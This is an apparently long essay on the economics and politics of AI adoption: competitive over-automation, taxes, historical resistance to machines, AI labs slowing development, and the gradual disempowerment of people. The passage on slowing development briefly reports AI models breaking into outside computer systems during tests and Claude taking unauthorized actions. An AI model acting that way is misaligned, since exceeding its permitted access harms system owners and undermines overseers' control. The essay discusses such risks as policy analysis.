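Hourly billing can discourage firms from using AI until a competitor offers a fixed price. Suppose a law firm charges $400 an hour for a ten-hour contract review and pays its lawyers $150 an hour, which leaves $2,500. If AI cuts the work to four hours, the firm bills $1,600 and keeps only $1,000, so it has a reason to keep working slowly. If a competitor then offers the review for a flat $3,000, the firm can keep the client only by matching that price, and using AI raises its margin from $1,500 to $2,400.

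### Why competing firms may automate too much

Once rivals start cutting costs, competition may push every firm to replace more workers than is good for any of them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that this can happen because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, but much of the resulting loss in sales falls on other firms.

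The model has *N* identical firms. At first, workers do all of each firm's tasks at a wage of *w* per task. AI can do a task for *c*, which saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. If a firm has already automated a share *α* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *kα*, where *k* measures this friction.

A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction *η* of the lost income from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore removes spending of

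*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firms share total spending equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only *ℓ*/*N* of revenue. Its profit from automating one more task is *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα*, and it stops when this reaches zero:

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of *ℓ* and stop earlier, at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. If workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of the wages they lose, each automated task reduces spending in the sector by *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. With *k* at $100, cooperating firms automate (70 − 35)/100 = 35% of tasks. Two competing firms each count half the loss and automate 52.5%. With very many firms, each ignores almost all of the loss and automates nearly 70%.

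The following table shows what happens to profits and workers' incomes, compared with no automation at all.

| | Tasks automated | Gain in each firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide together | 35% | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| Two competing firms | 52.5% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Ten competing firms | 66.5% | 1.2% | 46.6% |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | 0% | 49% |

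In the last row, workers have lost almost half their income and the owners are no richer than before they bought any AI. More capable AI can widen the gap between the competitive and cooperative rates of automation. If AI also produces more per task, each firm expects to win customers from the others by automating further, but when all of them do so, none gains market share.

### An externality that talking cannot fix

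The two hospitals could have left their old records system by promising to switch, because each would have switched if the other did. But such a promise doesn't help the firms in this model, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Rivals' automation lowers a firm's revenue, but it doesn't change the profit from automating one more task.

Suppose two firms agree to stop at 35%, which gives each a gain of 6.1% of its wage bill. If one secretly goes on to 52.5%, its gain rises to 7.7% and the other's falls to 3.1%. The other firm then does better by breaking the agreement too, and both end up with 4.6%. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side has a reason to act in a way that leaves both worse off. Joint restraint isn't stable, so the problem is an externality rather than a coordination failure.

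An agreement among some of the firms would do little to limit automation. If five out of ten firms coordinated, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks, while each of the other five would still automate 66.5%. A tax on profits wouldn't change any firm's choice, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income wouldn't either, since the payment doesn't depend on how many workers a firm replaces.

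They recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). With very many firms and the figures above, the tax would be $35 for a task that used to earn a worker $100. American taxes currently encourage automation, since they fall more heavily on labour than on equipment and software.

### Whether the trap is real

The size of the problem depends mostly on how much income displaced workers lose. The example assumes that they recover only 30% of it, which is pessimistic by historical standards. A 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced American workers who left struggling firms lost about 25% of their earnings in the long run. If displaced workers recovered 75% of their income (*η* = 0.75), cooperating firms would automate 57.5% of tasks. That is 12.5 percentage points below the competitive level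 of 70%, compared with 35 points in the example. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, competition would produce too little automation.

AI could displace people much faster than the factory closures of the 1980s did, but it hasn't yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and attributed about 55,000 of them to AI. Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute sees little evidence of large-scale displacement in the data or in fairly optimistic forecasts of what AI will do. When the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026, chief executive Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. By November, only a quarter of American businesses reported using AI for anything.

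Lower prices are a more basic difficulty for the model. Its firms produce as much as before, so when spending falls, they sell the same goods for less. If customers from outside the sector spend an amount equal to the original wage bill, and there are very many firms, prices fall by about 16%. This does little to compensate workers who have lost 49% of their income, but the outside customers can buy about a fifth more for the same money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas omit this gain because they add up only profits and workers' incomes. They acknowledge that measuring welfare in money understates the benefit when AI raises output.

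Gans reaches a more favourable result. In his model, AI adoption generally lowers prices and benefits consumers in the long run, and it can even raise the profits of firms that don't adopt. The model leaves out lost wages, so it doesn't show whether displaced workers would share in the benefit.

Falling wages may also slow adoption, because they make automation less attractive. If the wage in the example dropped from $100 to $60, competing firms would automate 30% of tasks and cooperating firms 9%. The gap between them would narrow only because workers had become poorer.

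Owners' spending also supports demand. In the model without friction, automation would stop reducing demand if owners spent half their profits in the sector, the same share that workers spend. With friction, owners' spending has less effect. It lowers automation by two competing firms from 52.5% to about 47%, but with very many firms the rate stays at 70%. Each of those firms automates until the last task saves it nothing, so automating that task adds no profit for owners to spend.

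Owners who don't buy the sector's goods may invest the money instead. MacDonell, an economist quoted by Finviz, disputes predictions of this kind, arguing that income from production always goes to someone, who will probably spend or invest it. Business investment overtook consumer spending as the main contributor to American growth in early 2026, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention as a possible sign of strain. But we would also expect this if owners were putting their profits into data centres.

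The layoff model leaves out the central bank, which partly determines whether saving turns into investment. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model a whole economy in which workers spend all their income and wealthy owners like to accumulate wealth. Automation moves income from workers to owners. If policy doesn't respond, spending falls and the economy can slump, but if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment, the same automation produces a boom.

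To keep everyone employed, the central bank has to let prices rise, because real wages must fall and employers seldom cut pay in money terms. Later, interest rates may reach zero, leaving the bank unable to cut them further. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour as well, though they say they aren't predicting a slump. In their results, the trap is a danger mainly when displacement is fast and the central bank can't cut rates further. MacDonell thinks the United States is far from that position.

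### When the harm falls on outsiders

Competition can also speed up adoption before anyone knows how dangerous a technology is. Suppose a system would earn a firm $10 million in its first year but has a one in five chance of causing $60 million of irreversible damage, of which the firm would pay only $15 million. The firm adopts the system because its expected gain is $10 million − 0.2 × $15 million = $7 million. For society, the expected result is $10 million − 0.2 × $60 million, a loss of $2 million. If a small trial could reveal within a year whether the system is dangerous, waiting would be better.

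In Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the best path is usually to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Firms that don't bear the full damage the technology causes adopt it too early, and a competitor's head start gives them little reason to wait.

In this model, more productive technology can justify slower adoption. If the system in the example were twice as productive and could do twice the damage, society's expected loss from adopting it immediately would double to $4 million. The firm's expected gain would also double, so its incentive to adopt would grow even as society had more reason to wait. This conclusion holds only if the damage rises with productivity and is hard to reverse. It has little relevance to software that drafts advertisements, where mistakes do little damage and the firm can correct them the next day.

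### Whether full automation is unavoidable

Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI agents, presents an extreme version of the argument about competition in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025). It argues that people discover the path of technology more than they choose it, since inventors who don't know of each other's work often arrive at the same idea once its prerequisites exist. In Mechanize's view, AI that can do a whole job is worth more than AI that only assists, so someone will build it, and countries that refuse to use it will fall behind. The company concludes that full automation of the economy is inevitable and that people can do little more than influence its timing. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its business is automating work.

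Independent inventions are good evidence that no single inventor is essential, but they are much weaker evidence about adoption. AT&T finished replacing its local operators almost ninety years after Strowger invented his automatic telephone switch, and people have restrained several technologies that they knew how to use.

| Technology | What happened | What a user could gain by ignoring the restraint |
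|---|---|---|
| Editing the genes of babies | A Chinese scientist did it in 2018, and a court sent him to prison | Fame, but little money |
| Supersonic passenger flight over land | The United States banned it in 1973 and ordered an end to the ban in 2025 | Shorter journeys for the few who could afford them |
| Nuclear power | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France kept its own | Steady electricity, which other sources can also supply |
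| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out | Cheaper refrigeration, but less trade |
| Biological weapons | A treaty of 1972 bans them, but the Soviet Union secretly built many more | A possible military advantage |

These cases refute the claim that people always use whatever technology makes possible. They are less helpful for predicting what will happen with AI, because in most of them nobody could gain much by using the technology while others held back. The Soviet Union broke the weapons treaty when it saw a large advantage in doing so and inspectors had no right to check. Growing ten times as fast as neighbouring economies would be a far greater advantage than any technology in the table offered.

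The Montreal Protocol on CFCs suggests a way round this problem. It restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside it, so a country that refused to join lost access to markets. Governments changed countries' incentives instead of relying on goodwill. It helped that only a few companies made the gases and that chemical companies could soon supply substitutes. AI chips also come from few suppliers, but there is no harmless substitute for the most capable AI.

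Mechanize treats incentives as given, although laws create many of them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that emerging technologies tend to go where the money is. Unlike Mechanize, he concludes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses make money. Mechanize would presumably reply that countries compete too, so a strict regulator only moves the work abroad. That reply is weaker for work such as nursing or construction, which has to take place where the customers are, than for software that a firm can buy from anywhere.

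Even if full automation is inevitable, its timing matters more than Mechanize allows, and so does whatever slows it. If it came in 2080 instead of 2040, a generation of workers could finish their careers under present arrangements, and researchers would have forty more years to make the systems safe.

### When an AI company slows down

AI companies have held back products before, usually for a short time. In two cases, a rival's release removed much of the reason to wait. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. Two graduates of Brown University released a similar model that August, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. It reversed that decision after ChatGPT appeared, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the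 public could already use had narrowed.

Pressure for a more general slowdown grew in the summer of 2026, after several AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of four leading companies signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, while its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether.

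On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had taken the further step of delaying *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It would begin work on its next model in January instead of November to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it.

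*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model-based estimate by the AI Futures Project that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research while pretraining waits, so much of the progress that the next model needs will go ahead. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the postponement to reach even a month.

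The delay still counts against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that no company can hold back at all. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay although its rivals had made no public promise to do the same. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters figures showing that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but if investors had expected a large loss, the price should have reflected it.

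Competition may reward some caution as well as speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and their competitors copy them to avoid losing recruits. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But the evidence is his own account of his own company, and a practice that impresses recruits may not greatly reduce risk.

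Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that leads on safety by building the most advanced models also pushes its rivals to build such models faster. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slower pace. A leader can spare a few weeks more easily than a company trying to catch up, and it gains more if everyone slows down. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it fell behind. What its rivals do with the six weeks will be a better test.

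Amodei recommends a law that would make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. For now, Anthropic has committed itself to only 14 days, as an experiment. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits restraint, though it may partly reflect the practical value of starting small. A company that adopts 14 days while believing 60 is prudent is behaving much like a firm that would automate less if its rivals had to do the same.

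Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risks. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

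A longer delay would require more companies, and probably more countries, to take part. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if all the leading developers joined and could prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would prefer the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could wait alone before China caught up.

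## Who gains and loses when institutions change

A law that made every leading AI company wait 60 days would be a new institution, and some of the people it affected wouldn't want it. A firm that keeps an outdated machine bears most of the loss itself, but when a country keeps an outdated rule, some people usually gain from it, and they may have the power to stop a change that would leave the country better off.

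### Why old rules last

The economic historian Douglass North argued in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) that rules can become locked in much as technologies do. A land registry, for example, is expensive to set up but can serve each additional landowner at little cost. People also learn skills that suit the rules they live under and form organisations to profit from them. Accountants and tax software companies have a reason to defend a complicated tax code, even one that nobody would design today, because their knowledge would lose value if the government simplified the code.

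North didn't expect competition to remove bad rules reliably. Voters and politicians often have a poor idea of what a different rule would do, whereas a firm that buys the wrong machine soon sees its costs rise. A better rule, such as a better tax code, is also harder to promote than a better machine because nobody owns it. The owner of a superior keyboard can pay people to try it and recover the money by charging later users.

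### Why a majority may reject a reform it would like

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Suppose 100 workers vote on opening their country to foreign trade. Forty work in export industries and know they will each gain 0.2 units of income. The other 60 work in industries that will shrink. Twenty of these will find better jobs and gain 0.2 each, while 40 will lose 0.2 each, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in.

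The reform would benefit 60 workers and raise total income by 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2 = 4. But each of the 60 uncertain workers expects a change of

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2)/60 ≈ −0.07,

so they all vote against the reform and it fails. The result doesn't depend on excessive caution. The workers in the example care only about their average income, and they all know that most people would gain.

In principle, the winners could compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid 0.133 into a fund, each of the 40 losers could be repaid the 0.2 they had lost, and each winner would still be 0.067 better off. An uncertain worker would then expect to gain about 0.02, and everyone would vote for the reform. But after the reform the 60 winners know who they are and hold a majority, so they can vote to stop paying. Workers who foresee this will ignore the promise of compensation and reject the reform. Nor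 can the losers be paid in advance, because nobody knows yet who they will be.

Governments do break such promises. After abolishing the feudal domains in 1871, Japan's new rulers kept paying stipends to the samurai who had served the domains. In 1876 they replaced the stipends with bonds, which gave most samurai a much smaller income.

Uncertainty can also lead people to accept a reform that most of them will regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 10 workers are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, so each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015 and votes in favour. Afterwards, the 70 losers know who they are and have the votes to repeal the reform. Voters who reject a good reform, however, never find out that it would have helped them, so the mistake is not corrected. Over time, uncertainty therefore favours existing rules.

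Fernandez and Rodrik saw this pattern in the trade reforms of Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms against the wishes of business, which later became their strongest defender. The history fits the model, but business support could also have grown because the firms that the reforms ruined had closed, leaving only the survivors.

In *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the paper, Antonio Ciccone objected that voters may keep a reform even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome. A reform encourages people to move into the activities it favours. Suppose 25 of the 70 losers have already paid to retrain for the growing industries. They would lose again if the reform were repealed, so they join the 30 winners in defending it. If this happens often, the main obstacle to reform is getting it adopted.

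A law that let AI do work now reserved for licensed professionals could meet the same resistance. An accountant might believe that most accountants would gain from it and still oppose it, because she can't tell whether she would be one of them. A trial in one region could give her some evidence before a vote on a permanent change.

### When rulers fear losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain why some rulers block technology that would make the economy richer, even though they could tax the gains. New industries enrich rival groups and bring workers together in cities, where they can organise, so allowing these industries may make a ruler more likely to lose power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the *political replacement effect*, by analogy with a firm's reluctance to destroy its own profits.

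In their account, economic losses alone aren't enough to make rulers resist. Rulers who are sure to stay in power can let the new industries grow and then tax them to make up the loss. But those who expect to lose power can't rely on a promise of compensation, because their successors would have no reason to keep it.

In the model, a new technology multiplies output by *α*. A ruler's advantage over possible challengers is *μ* if he allows the technology and *γμ* if he blocks it, where *γ* is at least 1. He keeps power with probability ½ + *μ* if he allows it and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he blocks it, with both limited to between 0 and 1. The last term reflects the citizens' stronger reason to replace a ruler who denies them the gain. He allows the technology if

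*α*(½ + *μ*) ≥ ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1).

The table applies this condition to a technology that raises output by 10%, when blocking it triples the ruler's advantage (*α* = 1.1 and *γ* = 3).

| Ruler's advantage (*μ*) | Chance of keeping power if he allows it | Chance if he blocks it | Value of allowing it | Value of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 65% | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
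| 0.35 | 85% | 100% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The ruler in the first row allows the technology because citizens would probably replace him if he refused. The ruler in the last row allows it because nobody can remove him, so he can safely tax the extra output. The two rulers in between block it because they can survive a refusal but could lose power after the change. Resistance is therefore strongest when political competition is moderate.

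Rulers have more reason to block change if holding power also brings them income that the technology wouldn't increase, such as rents from land worked by serfs. A foreign threat gives them less reason to block it. If an enemy had a 50% chance of conquering the country with the old technology and a 45% chance with the new one, the ruler in the third row would allow the change, because 0.94 × 0.55 is slightly more than 1.00 × 0.50. The ruler in the second row would still block it.

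### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Officials in his empire had feared since the 1790s that factories would create a class of revolutionary workers. In Russia, the government of Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, held back industry for similar reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson say that Russia built only one railway line during his reign. It built at least two, a short line near St Petersburg that opened in 1837 and the line from St Petersburg to Moscow that opened in 1851, but it still lagged far behind Britain, which had built more than 6,000 miles of track by 1850.

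Both governments changed course after a shock. Austria began to promote industry after the revolution of 1848. Russia began large-scale railway building and freed its serfs after losing the Crimean War. The Russian government's earlier fears proved reasonable, because industrial growth brought unrest in the cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905.

The British aristocracy did little to invent or build industry, but it didn't resist it. The House of Lords protected the aristocracy's position, many landowners had commercial investments, and the aristocracy gave up power slowly through a series of reforms. In Germany, the Prussian landowners known as Junkers opposed factories in the east before 1848. Their opposition faded after they allied with industrialists, which gave them political security and tariffs on imported grain.

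Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce Paul Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing output per person, which show how far the four countries diverged. The estimates use Britain in 1900 as the baseline of 100.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Germany pulled ahead of Russia and Austria-Hungary mostly after 1860, when all three governments were encouraging industry. Rulers' earlier resistance to industry can explain that gap only if the delay it caused had lasting effects, perhaps through poor schooling or the late end of serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative". They had no independent measure of how secure each elite felt, so they could end up calling an elite secure just because it didn't resist. Quotations from the period are good evidence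 that some rulers feared industry, but weaker evidence that they feared it because they faced a middling level of political competition.

### The threshing-machine riots

People without political power can also resist. In early nineteenth-century England, threshing (beating grain loose from its husks) provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. A horse-powered machine let one worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered machine ten times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across the country over two years. Rioters burned farm buildings, smashed machines and sent threatening letters in the name of a mythical Captain Swing.

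Historians disagree about how far the machines caused the riots, since there had also been a poor harvest and a revolution in France. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses agricultural surveys and newspaper advertisements for farms to identify where there were machines. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils, because early machines were worth using only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots after 1830, although they hadn't had more unrest before then.

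By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 riots. That figure is far too high to take literally, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a published advertisement that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each actual machine led to roughly 0.7 riots.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter work could look for another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze animals. These comparisons don't use the differences in soil, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect, but they suggest that workers fight a machine harder when they have fewer other ways to make a living.

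The army put down the riots, and a special court passed 252 death sentences. Even so, the rioters may have slowed mechanisation. In an earlier policy brief, *Rage against the machines* (2018), Caprettini and Voth reported that farmers in riot areas afterwards avoided new machines of all kinds and that inventors near the riots patented less. The 2020 article omits these findings, so they are less secure than the rest. If these findings are right, the riots changed farmers' payoffs, because a farmer now had to weigh the wages a machine would save against the risk of losing his barn. The riots also helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, according to research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck.

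### Who may read a scan

Radiologists have much more influence over their work than farm labourers had. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, yet demand for radiologists has since reached a record. American regulators have approved hundreds of AI models for medical images, according to Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists' services?*. As Jones noted, radiologists do much more than read scans. Rules about licensing, liability and payment also favour keeping a doctor involved.

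Radiologists remain responsible for the final report even when they use AI. *AI and radiology's evolving clinical role* concludes that letting software report on its own would require a major shift in regulation and liability. The software saves much less time if a radiologist still has to look at every image.

Liability can lead a hospital to keep a radiologist even if software is more accurate. Suppose the hospital pays a radiologist $20 to read a scan, which covers the radiologist's insurance. Software costs $1 a scan, but the hospital must pay any damages itself. If one scan in 50,000 leads to an award of $500,000, damages add $10 a scan, and the software is still cheaper at $11. If juries award damages twice as often when no doctor has looked at the scan, the cost rises to $21 and the hospital keeps the radiologist.

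Fear of lawsuits also creates more work for radiologists because other doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) names liability as one cause of record imaging volumes, along with an ageing population.

Payment rules work in the same direction. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays one fee for taking a scan and another for a doctor to interpret it. If software alone interpreted the scan, generally nobody could collect the second fee.

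The savings may also be too small for hospitals to push hard for the change. Radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. That article is a radiologist's defence of the profession, and the figure understates what the work costs patients and insurers, since many American radiologists bill separately from the hospital. Its stronger argument is that most of the approved tools look for a single problem on a single type of scan, whereas a radiologist may have to assess dozens of organs at once.

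Screening for diabetic eye disease shows that the rules can change. In 2018 American regulators authorised software that detects the disease without a doctor reading the images, and Medicare later began paying for it. Ordinary clinics can use the software for patients who might otherwise have skipped the test, so specialists had less to lose from it than radiologists would from software that read chest scans.

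### When AI makes bargains cheaper

Patients rely on licences partly because they would find it hard to check a doctor's competence themselves. Economists call the effort of finding, negotiating with and monitoring other people *transaction costs*. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain why firms exist, since an employer doesn't have to negotiate a new contract for every task.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of the work of finding suppliers, agreeing terms and checking results at very low cost, which could change which business arrangements are profitable. Suppose a firm can design a product itself for $1,000 or buy the design for $800. If finding a designer, agreeing terms and checking the work adds $300, the firm will design the product itself. If an agent cuts that $300 to $50, the firm will buy the design. But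 agents may also make it cheaper to manage staff, so firms won't necessarily shrink.

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to spread first where people already pay someone to act for them, or where large websites already match buyers with sellers. They also predict faster adoption where customers' wishes are simple. A home seller, for example, mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer also cares about schools, the commute, the layout and much else that is hard to explain to an AI agent.

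Easier transactions don't always improve a market. If an agent can apply for every job with no effort, employers may receive thousands of applications from people with little interest in the work. Employers might then charge for applications or rely more on personal recommendations, replacing one institution with another. Agents could also make new kinds of markets practical, because they can collect far more detail about people's preferences than a form can.

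Companies that profit from high transaction costs have a reason to preserve them. Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that large online platforms could keep customers dependent on them by restricting outside agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI browser that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. *The Coasean Singularity?* also discusses how platforms might exclude rival agents, though one of its authors works for Amazon.

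Agents might help people negotiate compensation for a reform by estimating each worker's losses and drafting thousands of separate contracts. This would help if the obstacle were the cost of bargaining. In the vote on trade, however, the obstacle was that the winners could later change the law and stop paying. Agents can help enforce contracts under existing law, but they can't stop a legislature from changing it.

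### Whether institutions would still serve people

People influence institutions deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. Workers and taxpayers can also bargain with employers and governments, partly because those institutions need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove much of this dependence. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, much of it funded by wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, firms would need fewer workers, and people without other income would have less influence as customers.

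Governments would face similar incentives. Suppose a government that cares only about revenue can spend $10 billion on schools. If better-educated workers will later pay an extra $15 billion in tax, it spends the money. If AI does most jobs and the workers will pay only $3 billion more, it doesn't, unless voters insist. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. They add that even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse orders. An automated security force would weaken that limit on power.

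This outcome could occur without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Each firm or government might replace people with AI because its competitors were doing so, while every system did what its owner asked. Attempts to correct the problem could also move it elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would rely on the government for income, but the government would no longer need their taxes.

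Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities, even though total output is enormous.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account leaves out conflict and people's ability to organise. The account's feedback loops nearly all make matters worse, but people have often resisted a technology or changed how others used it. They may also act before the technology arrives. The expectation of very powerful AI could provoke political upheaval, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because depositors rush to withdraw their money.

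The riots of 1830 support part of this reply, since labourers did fight back and may have slowed the spread of machines. But the rioters lived in a country that still needed farm workers and human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and organise, but they worry that resistance will become less effective as AI takes over work and policing. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest while institutions still need people. Jedlička shows that steady decline is only one possible future, but doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

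Elections also give governments a reason to serve people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. These examples show that political rights can protect people who contribute little labour or tax, but not that the rights would last if hardly anyone contributed. Pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still taxes and employs its citizens.

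Some critics of economic reasoning make a related argument about autonomy, the ability to survive and pursue one's plans when others are hostile. Economists usually compare small changes under normal conditions, but power often depends on what would happen in the worst case. A country that buys its military supplies from a rival saves money in peacetime but could lose those supplies in a conflict. Similarly, a government may save money with each task it hands to AI while gradually losing its ability to manage without AI.

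These critics oppose taxes on the value of land, which many economists favour, for the same reason. Suppose a community hall stands on land that a shop would rent for $50,000 a year. A tax of 80% of that rent would cost the hall $40,000 a year, whatever it earned, and might force it to close. Supporters of the tax reply that the government could share the revenue among all citizens. If the hall had 40 members and each received $1,000 a year, they could pay the tax together.

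Economists can also treat autonomy as something worth paying for, like insurance. Game theorists can already explain why a country might fight for territory worth less than the war would cost, because giving it up could invite further demands. A government could pay to keep enough trained people to run its tax offices and its army without AI. But the spending would look wasteful in any year when nothing went wrong, and a rival that skipped it would have more to spend on AI.

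## How markets compare with learned optimisation

For things that people buy and sell, prices coordinate millions of decisions that nobody oversees, in much the same way as the procedure that trains an AI model. The comparison helps explain which changes a market can find by itself and which it tends to miss. For example, no market prices a government's ability to run its tax offices without AI, so that ability could disappear without anyone's accounts recording a loss.

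### How training adjusts a network

A *learned optimisation process* improves a system by repeatedly adjusting it to do better on a measured objective. Training a neural network is one example. The network contains adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually uses *gradient descent*, which measures the network's error, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

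A program with a single parameter shows the idea. Suppose it predicts the price of a home, in thousands of dollars, by multiplying the floor area by *w*, which starts at 2. A home of 100 square metres sells for 300, but the program predicts 200. Its squared error is *E* = (100*w* − 300)² = 10,000. The derivative of *E*, which is the rate at which the error changes as *w* rises, is 2 × (200 − 300) × 100 = −20,000. Because this is negative, raising *w* will help. With a step size of 0.00002,

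new *w* = 2 + 0.00002 × 20,000 = 2.4.

The prediction rises to 240 and the squared error falls to 3,600. Training repeats such steps on a huge number of examples.

In a real network, an early parameter affects the error only through many later calculations. *Backpropagation* starts from the final result and works backwards, multiplying by the derivative of one step at a time. One backward pass computes the derivative for every parameter, which takes far less computation than testing billions of parameters one by one.

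### Prices as derivatives

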